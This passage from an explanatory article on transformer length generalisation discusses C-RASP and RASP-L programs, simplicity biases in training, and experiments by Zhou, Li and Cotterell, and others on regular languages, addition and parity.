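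The main experiment covered 125 regular languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Transformers generalised on the languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the others. The pattern was the same with ten times as many training strings, and for 50 more complicated languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols. As in the earlier experiments, the choice of settings and runs favoured success. The settings used for each language were those that gave the highest accuracy at the greatest test lengths, and training started from up to 1,000 sets of random weights to find five runs that fitted the training range perfectly. Averages over those five runs still show the gap between the two groups of languages.

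*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives two possible reasons for the disagreement with Li and Cotterell. Li and Cotterell tested only three regular languages that have C-RASP programs but lie outside their own class, and their networks had to accept or reject strings, whereas networks in the larger test had to output the automaton's state after every symbol. This makes the problem much easier for any learner, because the training data include the states it would otherwise have to infer. The larger test therefore doesn't establish that transformers can learn all these languages from yes-or-no labels alone.

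### Is it a preference for simplicity?

Most of these experiments compare tasks that have a C-RASP program with tasks that don't, so they do not test whether training prefers shorter programs to longer ones. The failures show only that transformers do not learn what their architecture cannot naturally express. The successes are more informative because, for every task with a C-RASP program, other C-RASP programs fit the same training data but fail on longer strings.

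An experiment by Zhou and colleagues compares two measures of simplicity, polynomial degree and the length of a RASP-L program. A transformer read 20 bits and had to output 1 only if all of them were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator, which minimises the degree of a polynomial, ignores those bits because they never vary, so it would output 1 for a string whose only 0s are among them. In RASP-L, one line can search the whole string for a 0, and ignoring the last five bits would make the program longer. The transformer was 100% accurate on test strings with a 0 among the last five bits or no 0 at all, as the shorter program would be. Zhou and colleagues note that networks without attention do not behave this way.

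Zhou and colleagues' experiments on addition are also evidence of a preference for short programs. With labels to match up the digits, addition has a short RASP-L program if the model writes the answer from right to left, because each carry depends only on the previous step. Writing from left to right needs a longer program, because a carry may depend on every digit still to come. They tested the models on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. Most right-to-left models were perfect once they had trained on sums of more than 40 digits. The left-to-right models did not generalise at all, and took longer to learn the training data.

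These results do not show that gradient descent finds the simplest hypothesis. The guess-and-check learner that Henry and colleagues analyse also favours simple functions, but it picks at random among all weights that fit, so it can give a different answer each time it runs on the same data.

Real training varies in this way too. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of parity on strings of up to 30 symbols, some were perfect at length 50 and others were not. Huang and colleagues found that networks of different sizes could all be perfect on the training lengths and still differ on longer strings. On one of the five simpler languages in Li and Cotterell's experiments, the best run reached 100% accuracy, but the mean across seeds and learning rates was 88.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Ties between equally simple hypotheses could explain some of this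 variation, but some of Li and Cotterell's runs may not have fitted the training data.

Networks also tend to fail gradually as strings get longer, whereas the minimum-complexity interpolator is right at every length if it finds the target. Zhou and colleagues neither expected nor observed such perfect generalisation in trained transformers. In their counting task, models trained on longer sequences could handle a wider range of lengths beyond the training data. They suggest that the failures may come from training noise and limited precision, or from the network learning a program close but not identical to the right one.

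A short program may also be hard for gradient descent to find. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a small transformer might find one by chance, but that a large one with random weights mixes many computations chaotically. It concludes that a short RASP program is not enough reason to expect a task to be easy to learn. Experiments by Shaw and colleagues support this. Their training objective explicitly rewarded short descriptions, but gradient descent still failed to find a parity network that scored thousands of times better.

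### Why a transformer fails on longer strings

When a transformer fits its training data but fails on longer strings, there are three possible explanations.

**The training strings were too short.** No learner can guarantee success when the training strings are shorter than the length complexity. Similarly, models failed at left-to-right addition because their training data lacked long chains of carries. Such chains are rare in sums of random digits, so a program that looks only a few digits ahead for a carry is nearly always right. When Zhou and colleagues added many sums with long chains to the training data, without increasing the number of digits, the models generalised.

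This explanation does not fit parity well. Strings of length 2 are enough to single out parity among two-state automata, and Li and Cotterell's LSTMs learned parity perfectly from strings of up to 40 symbols. However, an LSTM's success shows only that the data are sufficient for some learner, not that they rule out every wrong function that is simpler for a transformer.

Differences between random seeds suggest that training can miss the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If one run generalises to longer inputs and another fails with the same data and architecture, then neither the data nor the architecture makes success impossible.

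**The target is complex by the architecture's measure of simplicity.** If so, the failure should persist across seeds, learning rates and training lengths, and disappear when the architecture or the task format changes. Parity fits this pattern, since transformers fail on it in every experiment described above but succeed when they can write out intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the architecture instead, repeating the same layers more times on longer inputs. Parity, addition and copying then have short programs that use a loop, and these transformers generalise better than ordinary ones.

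To tell these explanations apart, one can build a correct network by hand and compare its penalty with that of the trained network. If the correct network has the lower penalty, training missed it, as happened in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment. If the trained network has the lower penalty, a better search would not help, and the next step is to train on longer strings. If the original strings were too short, longer ones will eventually rule out the wrong function, and the correct network will then have the lowest penalty among those that fit. If the lowest penalty among networks that fit keeps rising as the strings get longer, the measure disfavours the target. Huang and colleagues' theorem shows that this happens under their penalty with addition and with copying arbitrary strings. It may also happen with parity, but they prove only that parity has no C-RASP program, and it is an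 open question whether every target without one makes the penalty grow.

The comparison depends on using the right simplicity penalty, and nobody has established which one ordinary training minimises, if it minimises any. To find out, one could train networks on data for which two penalties favour different hypotheses. For example, the training strings could have up to 50 symbols and at most two 1s, with a string labelled positive if it contains exactly one 1. The smallest automaton that fits this data has two states and computes parity, so it accepts a string with three 1s. The short counting program "the number of 1s is one" rejects it. If transformers consistently rejected such strings while LSTMs accepted them, each architecture would appear to have its own simplicity penalty. If the answers changed with the random seed, neither penalty would describe what training does.
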